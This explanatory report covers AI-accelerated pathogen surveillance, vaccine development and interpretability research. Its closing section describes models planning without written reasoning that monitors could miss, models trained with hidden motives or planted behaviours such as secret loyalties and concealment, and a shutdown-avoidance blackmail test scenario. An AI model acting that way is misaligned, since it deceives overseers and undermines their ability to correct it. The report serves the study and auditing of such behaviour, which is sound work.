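SecureBio also sends people out most days to collect nasal swabs from the public in Boston, and they had gathered more than 16,000 by March. The laboratory sequences the swabs in batches. For many of the viruses it finds, it can recover a nearly complete genome, which is much harder to do from sewage. Sampling people directly takes more staff, though, and better AI will not remove the need for people to collect the swabs.

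### What AI has taken over

The best evidence that AI helps comes from SecureBio's review of flagged reads. The software flags only a small fraction of reads, but as the network grew, the number of flagged reads threatened to overwhelm the reviewers, who were also the experts supposed to be improving the detection methods.

SecureBio now gives the flagged reads to general-purpose frontier models first. Each model receives the software's notes on the read, written criteria for judging it, and access to BLAST, a tool that searches public databases for similar sequences. The models handle clear-cut cases and leave the rest to people, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%, so the same staff could check about five times as many flags. But SecureBio's update doesn't give an error rate, and missing a read can matter far more than wasting staff time, since a new virus might first appear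 as only a few odd reads.

Researchers have also trained specialized models on genetic sequences. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes one with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its developers trained it on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, or letters of genetic code, from sewage. It learned to predict the next piece of a genetic sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. A model that has learned what sewage normally contains could help sort reads or pick out unusual ones. The paper presents METAGENE-1 as a first step, and the gain that SecureBio reported a year later came from general-purpose models. But a successor would have much more data to learn from, because CASPER has since released about 240 times as many letters.

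Better software could improve detection more than faster review would. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) has been developing a way to find pathogens without comparing reads to known genomes, which matters most for a virus unlike any in the databases. Agents are well suited to this work because they can test new methods on stored data. For example, they could remove measles from the reference database and check whether the program still finds it in samples known to contain it. Routine software engineering also helps. One of SecureBio's programs for detecting signs of genetic engineering had slowed from seconds to hours as the data grew, and fixing inefficient code cut that to a few minutes.

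Choosing where to sample is also partly a research problem. A model can compare a hundred combinations of airports and treatment plants before anyone installs a sampler. The model still needs field data, because only sequencing the waste could have revealed the 13-fold difference at Logan.

### How much faster the work could go

The labor share differs so much between these tasks that a single figure for pathogen detection would be misleading. The shares below are assumptions chosen to show the range.

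| Task | Assumed labor share | Time now | Time with labor 10 times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a new analysis method on existing data | 0.9 | 3 years | 7 months | 5.3 |
| Building a national sampling network | 0.3 | 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 |
| Getting from one sample to a notification | 0.14 | 7 days | 6.1 days | 1.1 |

The last row assumes that analysis and review take one of the seven days, and that shipping, laboratory work and sequencing take the rest, so even instant analysis would save only a day. Robots could speed up the laboratory work, and SecureBio is exploring which parts to automate, but automation requires equipment as well as research.

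IFP, the think tank that published the Great Refactor, says the main bottlenecks in building a detection network are access to samples and steady money for sequencing. The US government already has valuable samples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects swabs and wastewater from thousands of international travelers each week, and another of its programs works with commercial laboratories on patient samples that tested negative for every known pathogen. Using more of these samples for metagenomic sequencing would mostly require agreements and funding. SecureBio put promising work on bacteria in nasal swabs on hold because it lacked capacity.

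Cheap research labor could also reduce the need for sequencing, which the formula doesn't account for. If better software could recognize a new virus from 10 reads instead of 100, a billion reads of Bay Area sewage would trigger an alarm at 0.043% instead of 0.43%. That would help as much as a tenfold cut in the price of sequencing. Finding out why the Ohio samples contained so little virus could help even more. Agents could look for explanations in the existing data, but laboratories would have to test those explanations by preparing the same sewage in different ways.

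A lower threshold also tends to produce more false alarms. CASPER's 27 sites would produce about 1,400 samples a year if each sent one a week. If one in 100 caused a false alarm, health officials would have to deal with about 14 false alarms a year.

### What officials do with an alarm

In 2025 a contractor sequencing US city sewage found pieces of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein together with what looked like synthetic genetic material. The contractor could not rule out a malicious origin and sent health officials a jargon-filled report just before a holiday weekend. Establishing that the sequence was a laboratory contaminant took several days and urgent calls to experts. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes the case and argues that earlier warnings are of little use if officials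 don't know how to interpret them or who has the authority to act.

BioWatch, a US government system for detecting biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials after raising false alarms. In 2024, sewage tests at several US sites detected H5 bird flu but could not tell whether it came from human infections or animal sources. Expensive investigations traced the virus to milk processing plants and water used to wash farm vehicles.

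A trial during the 2026 soccer World Cup shows that a detection can be hard to interpret even when the laboratory work goes well. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes how Biobot, a sewage-monitoring company, sequenced 579 samples over ten weeks from areas with about 14 million people, using probes for more than 3,000 viruses. At one site it found rubella. The amount stayed flat from week to week, whereas an outbreak would normally grow or fade, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. An online search then found a nearby facility that makes rubella products. The company was fairly sure that the facility explained the finding, but it had no validated PCR test for rubella in sewage to confirm this.

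Biobot told its partners about a worrying detection in under 12 hours on average. Health departments then wanted to know how much to trust a weak signal and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison now consider the response the part of the system that most needs investment. Their company sells the sequencing, so they had little commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

Some of the missing preparation is research work that agents could do, such as drafting a plan for each kind of alarm, putting a technical report into plain language, or helping design the PCR test that confirms a finding. The Center for Health Security wants tiers of concern, each tied to specific actions, because the right response depends on context. Anthrax bacteria in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, are unremarkable, while a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error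 and call for a second test. Health departments still have to agree on the plans, practice them and decide who can act on weekends.

PulseNet, a US network that sequences bacteria from food poisoning cases, suggests that early detection by sequencing can work. It introduced sequencing in phases, with shared standards and trained staff in every state, and it prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. But it looks for known bacteria, which are easier to plan for than an unknown virus.

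Earlier detection also helps more with some diseases than with others. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modeled outbreaks in a deployed military population and compared three ways of deciding what to sequence. Continuous environmental sampling found a COVID-like outbreak sooner than waiting for symptoms or for signals from wearable sensors. Its advantage shrank when the disease spread very fast or most infected people had symptoms, because patients soon reveal such outbreaks themselves.

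Early detection can help even before the local health department decides what to do. Sequencing can supply part or all of the new pathogen's genome, and test and vaccine developers anywhere can start work from a good genome sequence.

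## Developing vaccines and drugs against a new pathogen

Once laboratories have a new pathogen's genome, they can design a vaccine in days. Testing it takes most of a year, because researchers have to make doses, give them to volunteers and wait to see who falls ill. Speeding up researchers' work therefore saves little time after an outbreak has begun, but it can save much more in the years before, when they can prepare vaccines and drugs for whole families of viruses.

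### From a genome to a protected population

A vaccine shows the immune system a harmless piece of a virus, called the antigen, so that the body can recognize the real virus later. A new vaccine normally goes through seven stages:

1. Design: researchers choose the antigen and write the genetic instructions for it.
2. Laboratory tests: they make small amounts and check that cells produce the right protein.
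3. Animal tests: they look for harmful effects and for an immune response.
4. Human trials: Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 compares doses in a larger one, and Phase 3 measures whether vaccinated people fall ill less often, usually among thousands of volunteers.
5. Approval: a regulator reviews the evidence.
6. Manufacture: factories produce doses in bulk.
7. Distribution: health services get the doses to people.

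Drugs and antibodies follow much the same path, though many of their trials enroll people who are already ill.

Most candidates fail, so developers used to finish one stage before paying for the next. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, reviewed vaccine development timelines with the consultancy McKinsey. Its *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) found that late-stage trials alone typically took three to four years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments covered the financial risk, and developers ran many stages at once. They combined trial phases, built up manufacturing before they knew whether a vaccine worked, and did some animal tests alongside human trials.

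### How long each stage took for COVID-19

Chinese authorities shared the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on January 11, 2020. Two days later, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalized the sequence of their vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The rest of the table is based on dates that CEPI collected.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days taken | Days since the genome |
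|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | 2 |
| Making the first batch | 40 | 42 |
| Preparing and starting the first human trial | 23 | 65 |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials | 133 | 198 |
| Phase 3 trial and US review | 144 | 342 |

Pfizer and BioNTech finished slightly sooner than Moderna. They tested several candidates side by side in a combined trial and reached Phase 3 about 13 weeks after their first human dose, while Moderna took 19. The United Kingdom authorized their vaccine on December 2. That was 326 days after the genome was published, and 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19 by then.

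China authorized a Sinopharm vaccine on day 193 and Russia authorized Sputnik V on day 213, both before Phase 3 results and based only on safety and immune responses. This was roughly four months before the United Kingdom authorized the Pfizer vaccine, so about a third of the wait for that vaccine was spent testing whether it prevented disease.

### What instant design would have saved

Designing the vaccine took 2 of Moderna's 342 days, or about 0.6% of the time. If design had taken no time, the vaccine would have been ready on day 340, a speed-up factor of 1 / (1 − 0.006), or about 1.006.

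Besides design, such a project needs people to write trial plans, analyze data and prepare files for regulators. If a tenth of the time in the other stages was spent waiting for labor of any kind, which is a guess, making that labor ten times faster would have brought authorization on day 311, a month earlier. Some of this saving had already happened by 2020. Pfizer used AI to clean its trial data as it came in and had the final database ready 22 hours after the last entries, a job that typically takes three to six weeks.

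A month is a small part of the project, but saving one would have prevented many deaths. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* cites an Imperial College London estimate that vaccines available within 100 days of the genome's publication would have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. That is 226 days sooner than the first authorization, so each day gained would have prevented about 37,000 deaths on average, and a month about a million. The average is crude because some days would have mattered more than others, and CEPI itself commissioned the research behind the estimate. Even so, speeding up a pandemic vaccine by a factor of 1.1 could easily do more good than speeding up a software project by a factor of 5.

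### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for first authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic pathogen, a goal the G7 and G20 countries have endorsed. The table compares CEPI's estimates for COVID-19 with two faster timelines, one in which developers use the best practice from 2020 at every stage and one that follows the 100-day plan.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Best practice throughout | 100-day plan |
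|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a candidate for human trials | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | about 8 weeks |
| Phase 3 trial | about 16 weeks | about 15 weeks | continues after first authorization |
| Regulatory review | about 5 weeks | about 3 weeks | about 1 week |

Following best practice at every stage would cut the total time to 250–300 days. The largest further time saving comes from authorizing the vaccine for the people at highest risk before anyone knows how well it prevents disease. Regulators would rely on blood tests showing a strong immune response while the trial continued and its results gradually justified wider use.

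China and Russia took the same shortcut in 2020. The shortcut would be safer if researchers already knew which immune response protects people, a measure known as a correlate of protection. Nobody knows this for an entirely new virus, and the best guide is experience with related viruses. CEPI accepts that the plan carries serious risks and should go ahead only if scientists and regulators have dealt with the worst of them in advance.

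CEPI lists five things that have to exist before an outbreak: prototype vaccines, a trial network, quicker measures of immunity, factories on standby, and good surveillance. Prototype vaccines and measures of immunity require a lot of research labor. The other three consist mostly of institutions, equipment and contracts, which AI agents can help plan but cannot supply.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress toward the goal. At the start of this year, its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) described the goal as "not yet achievable in many areas". Four months later, an outbreak tested whether it could be met.

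### The Bundibugyo outbreak

On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus for which no approved vaccine existed. By November 29 the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

In the Bundibugyo emergency, researchers gave the first volunteer an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. The same step took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, according to Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. The World Health Organization had estimated that it would take six to nine months to have any vaccine ready for trials, according to *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*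 by Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus reached efficacy testing no sooner than Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine had, even though AI had improved enormously in the six years between. The Bundibugyo vaccine, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, entered an efficacy trial on November 30, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Moderna's vaccine had reached Phase 3 on day 198.

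The two timelines start from different events, and conditions in the Congo were much harder. In an interview for Kelland's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, Aurélia Nguyen, CEPI's deputy head, pointed to the more than 100 armed groups in the region. But the delays CEPI describes had little to do with design. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that laboratories already had adaptable tests and blood samples from survivors, but lost time arranging permission and transport to move samples across borders. Few facilities could test the vaccines in animals, and there was no quick way to measure an immune response to the virus.

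Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, was also delayed. WHO's advisers recommended against a Phase 3 trial of it in May. They recommended one on July 31, when new data suggested that the vaccine might also protect against Bundibugyo, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). CEPI had to fund four studies of whether people vaccinated against other Ebola viruses have antibodies that recognize this one. Researchers could have done most of that work years earlier, and Ervebo might then have entered its trial well before October.

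### Research that can finish before an outbreak

The two days it took to design Moderna's vaccine are also misleading, because the scientists started from years of work on related coronaviruses. Research on SARS and MERS had identified the spike protein as the right antigen and shown how to hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. The formula leaves out this earlier work because it was finished before the measured period began.

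Researchers can deliberately prepare for a new virus by developing a prototype vaccine against a representative member of its family and testing it in animals and a small human trial. If a dangerous relative appears, they keep the manufacturing method and most of the safety data and change only the antigen. Fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause disease in people, so covering the most threatening ones is a large but finite job.

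Much of that job is research labor, such as comparing thousands of viral genomes, predicting the shapes of proteins, choosing antigens and interpreting trial results. If labor takes up half the time in a five-year prototype project, which again is an assumption, making it ten times faster would shorten the project to two years and nine months. Cheap automated labor could also get work started on viruses that nobody is studying. Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so researchers had given priority to the more common Ebola virus. PREPAIR-VAC (2026), a four-year EU project to design vaccines with AI ahead of outbreaks, began in October 2026.

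Broad antivirals attack something many viruses share, such as the enzyme that copies their genes. Doctors can try them on patients as soon as an outbreak begins. The PARTNERS trial is testing one of these drugs, remdesivir, and the antibody MBP134 against the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus. IPPS calls it the fastest randomized trial of Ebola treatments ever. It enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the outbreak was declared, when no vaccine designed for the virus had entered an efficacy trial.

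A shortage of ideas is only one obstacle to developing antivirals. In January, IPPS found that candidates were concentrated in the early stages of development, with few advancing to mid-stage trials. It listed remdesivir among those that had recently dropped out of the pipeline, and attributed such losses to fading outbreaks and changes in company strategy. AI agents would help more by finding drugs good enough to be worth a trial, or new uses for drugs that have already passed safety tests, than by adding more early-stage candidates.

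### Antibodies designed by AI agents

The best-known experiment in this area is the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. Its task was to design nanobodies, which are small antibodies of a type found in llamas and camels, against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus.

The Virtual Lab is a team of language-model agents with different roles. One acts as the principal investigator, setting the agenda and drawing conclusions. Others act as an immunologist, a biologist and a machine-learning expert, and a critic looks for errors. A human researcher guides the team. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes the method that the agents put together:

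1. Start from four known nanobodies.
2. Use ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, to suggest promising mutations.
3. Predict with AlphaFold-Multimer how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
4. Refine the result with Rosetta, a program that models the physics of proteins.
5. Combine the scores and choose the best designs.

The agents chose 92 designs this way, and researchers then made and tested them. According to the summary in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), two of the designs (about 2%) bound better to recent variants. One gained the ability to bind to JN.1 and KP.3, and the other to JN.1 only.

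Two successes are useful, since a developer needs only one good antibody to proceed. But the agents had a strong starting point, because they were modifying nanobodies that people had already discovered. To work as a drug, an antibody must also do more than bind to the virus. It must stop the virus from infecting cells, last long enough in the body and cause no harm, and the experiment did not establish any of this.

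A later system, described in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), designed nanobodies that were much less like known ones. Its agents also revised the criteria they used to score their own designs. Researchers tested 24 nanobodies, and three (12.5%) bound to their target. In the loop that usually matters most for binding, they shared less than 20% of their sequence with any antibody in a standard database. However, they bound fairly weakly. The best had a dissociation constant of 300 nanomolar (a lower number means tighter binding), and antibody drugs often reach one nanomolar or less.

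A higher success rate speeds up the search because a laboratory has to make fewer designs. To get ten binders, it would need about 460 designs at the first rate and 80 at the second. The two rates measure different things, however, so they do not show that one system is six times better. *Nanobodies in biomedicine*, a 2026 review, lists several newer design programs, including Chai-2, BoltzGen and JAM, and describes their success rate as relatively high. If that holds for the proteins of new viruses, a small laboratory could find a candidate in one round of tests, though the later stages would take as long as before.

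### The first AI-designed vaccine in people

AI-designed vaccines are further along than the antibodies and have reached a first human trial. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to compare the genomes of sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 as well as many bat viruses. They looked for features that had barely changed as the viruses evolved and built the vaccine's antigen from those. They hope one vaccine could protect against the whole group, including viruses that have not yet infected people.

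According to Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (June 2026), the vaccine was safe and volunteers produced antibodies that recognized several sarbecoviruses. But the immune responses were modest, and nobody knows how long they last or whether they prevent infection. The vaccine consists of DNA, which a jet of liquid carries through the skin. A different delivery method might get a stronger response from the same antigen, but finding out would require more trials.

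Designing vaccine antigens before an outbreak is the kind of project that would gain most from cheap research labor, because agents could work on many virus families at once without an urgent deadline. Each antigen would still have to be tested in animals and human volunteers, so someone would have to choose which few to test.

### Why trials take so long

Vaccine trials take time partly because the immune system needs two to three weeks to respond fully to a dose. If a vaccine requires two doses 28 days apart, researchers have to wait at least six weeks, nearly half of the 100 days, after a volunteer's first dose to see the full effect.

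A Phase 3 trial must then wait for people to fall ill. Suppose 30,000 people take part, half of them receive a placebo, and the trial needs 150 cases of disease for a clear result. If one in 200 unvaccinated people falls ill each month, the placebo group will have 75 cases a month. If the vaccine prevents nearly all cases in the other group, the trial will need about two months after the first six weeks, or roughly 15 weeks in all. The COVID-19 trials took about that long. The wait grows if the outbreak fades, so successful public health measures can delay the vaccine.

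Better trial design has shortened these stages more than any other innovation. Phase 3 trials typically lasted 26 to 48 months, but those for the first COVID-19 vaccines approved by strict regulators took about four months. Developers combined phases, recruited very quickly (Pfizer had enrolled 30,000 people by day 54) and chose trial sites where cases were forecast to rise. Agents could cheaply improve forecasting and statistical design between outbreaks, since both are research work.

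The Bundibugyo trial, called Tumaini, also tests several vaccines together, so researchers can add a new candidate without setting up a separate trial. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains the trial's use of ring vaccination, in which researchers offer a vaccine to people who have been in contact with a confirmed case. These contacts are much more likely than the average person to catch the disease, so the trial can get an answer from fewer volunteers. If one contact in 20 fell ill instead of one person in 200, the trial would need a tenth as many volunteers.

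Ring vaccination works only if health workers can find the contacts of infected people, and Lurie and Kelland judge that contact tracing in the outbreak area is far too weak. PATH's *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* describes how CEPI and PATH, a nonprofit, assessed AI for drafting trial plans. AI can draft the plan for a ring vaccination trial, but people still have to go from village to village and win the trust of families who have just lost someone.

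Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that an AI system chooses, could speed up the steps before human trials, but they would have a limited effect on the total time to authorization. Moderna took 63 days to get from a finished design to the first volunteer. If robots had halved that, authorization would have come on about day 310 instead of day 342. Automated laboratories could help more before an outbreak, when researchers might have hundreds of designs to make and test and no human trials to wait for.

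Computer models may eventually replace some tests. CEPI hopes they will help predict side effects and identify which immune responses protect people, and developers can already skip some animal studies when a vaccine uses a familiar platform. But models can only be trained to do this with data from earlier trials, and there would be little such data for a virus family against which nobody has tested a vaccine in people.

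### Making the doses

Manufacturing delayed the first COVID-19 vaccine authorizations less than the trials did, because companies started production early and accepted the risk of having to discard the doses. AstraZeneca began commercial-scale production in the summer of 2020, while Phase 2 was still under way. After authorization, factories could not supply everyone at once, some countries banned exports, and poorer countries waited longest.

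Preparation has since made the first doses much quicker to produce. The Serum Institute made enough Bundibugyo vaccine for the early trials within 14 days of receiving the materials, helped by its experience with the same platform. It had needed 16 days for a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 2025. AI might help a factory design a better process or predict how long a vaccine will keep, but it cannot provide spare production lines or raw materials during an emergency.

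The institute has made about 620,000 doses, though nobody yet knows whether the vaccine works. If it does, health workers can start using the doses as soon as regulators agree, and their main problem will be finding the people who need them.

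## Understanding what happens inside AI models

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. It is a defense because a developer or user who can read a model's internals might notice a deception or hidden goal that its answers conceal. The work consists of thinking, coding and running experiments on computers, so AI agents can take over much of it. But nobody can reliably tell a correct explanation of a model from a convincing wrong one, and agents could produce many of both.

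### Reasoning that models don't write down

Overseers currently rely on simpler evidence. Leading models usually write out some of their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read that text and flag problems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing.

Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what happens inside them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In one AISI test, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed at most about six minutes' worth, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report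 on the findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything could also plan a deception without writing it down, and a monitor that reads only the model's text would miss the plan. The reasoning still has to take place in the numbers the model computes, where interpretability researchers try to read it.

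### From numbers to explanations

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which changes it. Researchers call these intermediate lists activations. The usual way to make sense of them has four steps:

1. Find the features. A model handles more concepts than it has numbers in a list, so the concepts overlap and a single number rarely stands for one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from just a few patterns out of a large collection. The patterns are the features, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as a place or a rule of grammar.
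2. Label them. Somebody looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and notes what they have in common.
3. Trace how they combine. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others on the way to an answer.
4. Intervene. Researchers change a feature inside the running model and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's research in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's features showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests that the Texas feature had contributed to the original answer.

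Even this result has a weakness, because the graph comes from a substitute network that imitates the original model and is easier to read. Running the intervention on the original model guards somewhat against errors in the imitation, but the features it changed belonged to the substitute.

### Where labor was short

In March 2025, Anthropic said that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what it saw in such graphs, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per prompt, one person working full time could trace fewer than 600 prompts a year. Šekrst and Geld point out that people use a production model billions of times a day.

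Labeling was the first step researchers automated. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. A neuron here is one of the individual numbers inside the network. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's response to each token and wrote a short description as its label. It then used only the label to predict how the neuron would respond to other passages. The label's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real responses, with 1 for a perfect match. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, got a label that scored 0.8 or more, and the great majority of labels scored poorly.

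Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because they often respond to several unrelated things. Features from sparse autoencoders are less mixed, and language models now commonly write labels for them. But a label can predict a feature's responses well and still be wrong. If a feature responds to legal arguments, and most legal arguments in the sample are in formal English, the label "formal English" will score well. It will fail on a casual text message disputing a parking fine. Šekrst and Geld note that OpenAI's researchers recognized this problem themselves.

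### Agents that audit other models

An alignment audit is a search for goals or habits that a model's developer did not intend. To find out whether audits work, Anthropic created a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. During training, a program called a reward model scores a model's answers. Anthropic taught this version of Claude that reward models give higher scores to answers with any of 52 odd features, such as chocolate in a recipe. It then trained Claude to produce answers with most of these features and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering the single motive behind the odd behavior.

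Anthropic first gave the game to four teams of human researchers, and three of them won. Human teams are slow, and people can't play again once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as necessary. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, single run | Find the hidden motive | 13% of runs |
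| Investigator, many runs pooled | Find the hidden motive | 42% of attempts |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that distinguishes a model with a planted behavior from one without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Find planted behaviors through hundreds of conversations, without knowing what to look for | 7 of 10 behaviors |

The investigator often fixated on its first idea. Pooling many runs helped with this, raising the success rate from 13% to 42%, but just four independent runs would have a 1 − 0.87<sup>4</sup> = 43% chance of at least one success. The agents must therefore have kept making the same mistakes or failed to recognize the right answer when one of them found it. The researchers had also developed the investigator on the same game, which may inflate its results. The red-teaming agent produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

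In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behavior in four ways, which gave them 56 models. Before they trained the models not to confess, some of the models admitted to their planted behavior in about half of the test conversations. Afterwards, the models that confessed least did so in only 1–2%.

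An agent then audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits, which is more than any human team could have done. The agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. They had another model write a wide variety of prompts and collected the audited model's answers, without looking inside it.

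Tools that read the model's internals gave mixed results. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, worked best. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for finding the planted opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Elsewhere, their answers were often too vague to help.

The agents also wasted good evidence. Some tools reliably turned up clues when the researchers ran them without the agents, but the agents used such a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or they followed a false lead. More capable agents may do better, because the evidence was already available.

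### Turning activations into English

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that skips the separate labeling step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short passages of English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

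The researchers score the match on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Before the main training, both copies train on summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6–0.8. People don't have to label anything and can read the result directly.

The method has already helped fix a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples contained questions that had been translated into English and answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

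The descriptions also contained signs that a model had recognized a test without saying so in its output. In one simulation, Claude could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers checked 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of their descriptions suggested a test. The percentages can therefore be used to compare tests, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

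In the hidden-motive game, agents with natural language autoencoders won 12–15% of the time without seeing the data used to plant the motive, while agents with other tools won less than 3%. These figures cannot be compared with the 13% from 2025 because the researchers used a different agent. An auditor with a success rate this low cannot show that a model is safe, but it can sometimes find a problem that other auditors would miss.

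The descriptions contain many false statements, including invented quotations from the text the model was reading. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighboring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because those can be checked against the text itself, and claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong just as often.

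### No proof checker for explanations

When an agent proves a program correct, a proof checker rejects every invalid step, but no comparable check exists for explanations of AI models. Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description does not show that the description is correct, because it can contain enough information to identify the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require the descriptions to mean anything. The descriptions stay readable because training begins with Claude's summaries and penalizes the verbalizer for straying too far from that style.

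*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) supports the objection with an experiment in which reconstructing a model's activations more accurately did not necessarily lead to reconstructing its behavior more accurately.

Suppose agents produce 10,000 explanations, of which 3,000 are true, and a check passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Researchers then accept 2,700 true explanations and 1,400 false ones, so about a third of what they accept is wrong. If cheap labor let them run ten times as many agents, they would accept ten times as many false explanations. A second check of the same quality would cut the share of errors to about 10%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Researchers have three main kinds of check, each with a different weakness.

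### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation of a model's behavior should help people predict that behavior in new cases. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces and tests such explanations. It collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an agent looks for odd behavior in the answers. The agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, changing one part of the prompt each time and counting how often the odd behavior recurs. Another model judges whether the experiments support the explanation.

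In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 described a short program that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the program's inputs, "max" and "min", caused most of the mistakes. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", only one answer of 30 was wrong.

A complete investigation costs about $1–2, so a thousand would cost less than a month's pay for one researcher. The experimental results are reliable because anyone can repeat them, but Karvonen and colleagues think many of the explanations are partly wrong or miss an important cause.

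They then used the experiments to test interpretability tools. An agent read a conversation and had to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools did not help other companies' models either. They usually picked up both the cause and the behavior, but hardly ever connected the two. Among changes that did affect the behavior, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

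The same researchers reexamined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the Russian answers. In each case, Claude could guess the cause from a description of the behavior, without looking inside the model. This weakens the claim that the tool found something that could not have been found without it, though listing a cause among several possibilities is less useful than having evidence for it.

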